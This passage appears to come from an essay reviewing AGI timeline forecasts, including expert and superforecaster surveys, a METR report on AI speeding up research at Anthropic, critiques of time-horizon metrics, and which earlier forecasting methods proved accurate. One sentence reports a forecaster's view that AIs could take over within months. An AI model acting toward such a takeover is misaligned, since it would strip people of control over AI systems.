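The February figures come from the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people at an invitation-only summit. It defines AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, and the median year for a 25% chance was 2030. Some said they would have named an earlier year if the question had left out physical work, because they expected robots to be the bottleneck.

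The later figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. This panel's definition of AGI requires an AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. More than half the panel must also agree that such an AI exists.

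The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. This implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

The panel's definition is easier to meet than the safety leaders' in one way, because it leaves out manual work, but harder in others. Selection probably explains more of the 17-year difference than the definitions do, since few people who think AGI is far away make a career of AI safety. However, the panel seems to have underestimated short-run progress. Its experts expected the longest task that AI could do with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

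The experts also answered a question close to Karnofsky's. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Karnofsky's estimate only ran to 2036, but even people whose median date for AGI is 2050 now give a far higher probability than the 10% he had to defend at length.

#### The changes of November 2026

Both surveys came before METR's report on Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy that is met when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. She had joined METR by then but had not worked on the report.

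In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. By then, a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In August, the one most optimistic about AI progress had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

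The same report made the forecaster Tom Davidson much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not held research back yet, but a shortage could still do so later. This is the old distinction between arrival and takeoff, and evidence about one is still much weaker evidence about the other.

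### Short "long" timelines and a current sceptic

Toner observed in 2025 that claiming anything like human-level AI might arrive before 2050 used to be bold. Her example was Karnofsky's 8,500-word 2016 post defending a chance of more than 10% by 2036. By 2025, even people with "long" timelines often expected it within a period that would once have counted as short. A commenter replied that this was true mainly in technology circles. Two months earlier, when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, they laughed and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

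The sceptics who follow AI closely no longer deny that it is improving fast. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests exaggerate how much work AI can do. He compared METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so an AI estimated to handle a 33-hour task would manage about an hour of real work at OpenAI. The gap was growing.

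Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this. It finds a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. METR's public estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rests largely on a combined score from tests in these subjects, so it could overstate the gain in ordinary research. METR says its redacted evidence mattered more, but outsiders can't check that.

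The time horizon has statistical problems too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise quickly from two minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked. It doesn't account for the rise since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

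Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend the test results directly to months or years of real work, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait. If real tasks lag behind test tasks by a factor of 33, and both double every 3.6 months, the lag is about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam reports that the lag is growing, which would make the wait longer if it continued, but he had only a few months of data.

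In another post, Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests that the main disagreement has shifted to how quickly AGI would change the world. Many sceptics now expect something called AGI within ten years, but think it will change the world slowly, perhaps adding half a percentage point to economic growth. Others think that AI able to do scientists' work would produce centuries' worth of new technology within a few years. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, which depends on AI's effects, these sceptics still have long timelines.

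### Which method did best

Estimates based on Hanson's question about past progress have been the least accurate so far. Claire Cardie had told him that language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human level in twenty years, which by his formula meant the rest would take another 80 years. Within about a decade, language models could write competent essays. His formula was based on steady progress, but effective compute was growing exponentially.

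The expert surveys did well on writing and coding, but the researchers' failure in 2022 casts doubt on whether they had any special insight in 2016. They may have been lucky to come as close as they did, predicting ten years for tasks that took five to seven. Their warning that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could come much earlier or much later than the median was sound, and any of the polls would have supported it.

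Estimates based on computing power pointed to roughly the right period. Grace had expected human-level AI to be unusually likely around when a brain's worth of hardware became affordable, which her main estimates put between 2019 and 2043. Computing power did drive progress, but some of her reasoning was wrong in ways that partly cancelled out. Hardware prices fell more slowly than she assumed, while companies spent far more than anyone had in 2015. Her calculation also left out the cost of training, which mattered most. The scientists who told Muehlhauser that software would be the bottleneck were partly right too, since better algorithms supplied nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

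AlphaGo was only partly a good guide to later systems. Yudkowsky was right that it showed how general the new methods were. But GPT-3 succeeded by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero had succeeded without any. GPT-3's success fits Hanson's belief in accumulated knowledge better than Yudkowsky's reading of the games. Training by trial and error, as in the Go programs, became important again when developers used it to improve language models at coding and mathematics. As in Go, a computer can check whether an attempt in those fields has succeeded.

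The reasoning in Open Philanthropy's inventory of open problems has held up best. Karnofsky and his advisers thought it a real possibility that deep learning, with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough, and that one method might solve several problems at once. Christiano took a similar view of known methods. Ten years later, nearly all the progress has come from deep learning, and a single type of model writes, translates, programs and proves theorems. GPT-3 learned from unlabelled data, by predicting the next word in ordinary text, so the main worry, that such learning might prove very hard, turned out to be unfounded.

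Karnofsky's advisers showed good sense about deep learning, but that doesn't confirm his estimate of at least 10%, which would be correct whether the true chance was 12% or 60%. His more confident lower limit of 1% was certainly too cautious as a guide to how much attention AI would need by 2026. Baumann's estimate of a 1–2% chance of AGI within ten years covers the period to late 2028, and he could still turn out to be right about the date. But he based it on seeing no ground-breaking results after AlphaGo, and GPT-3 appeared less than two years after he wrote.
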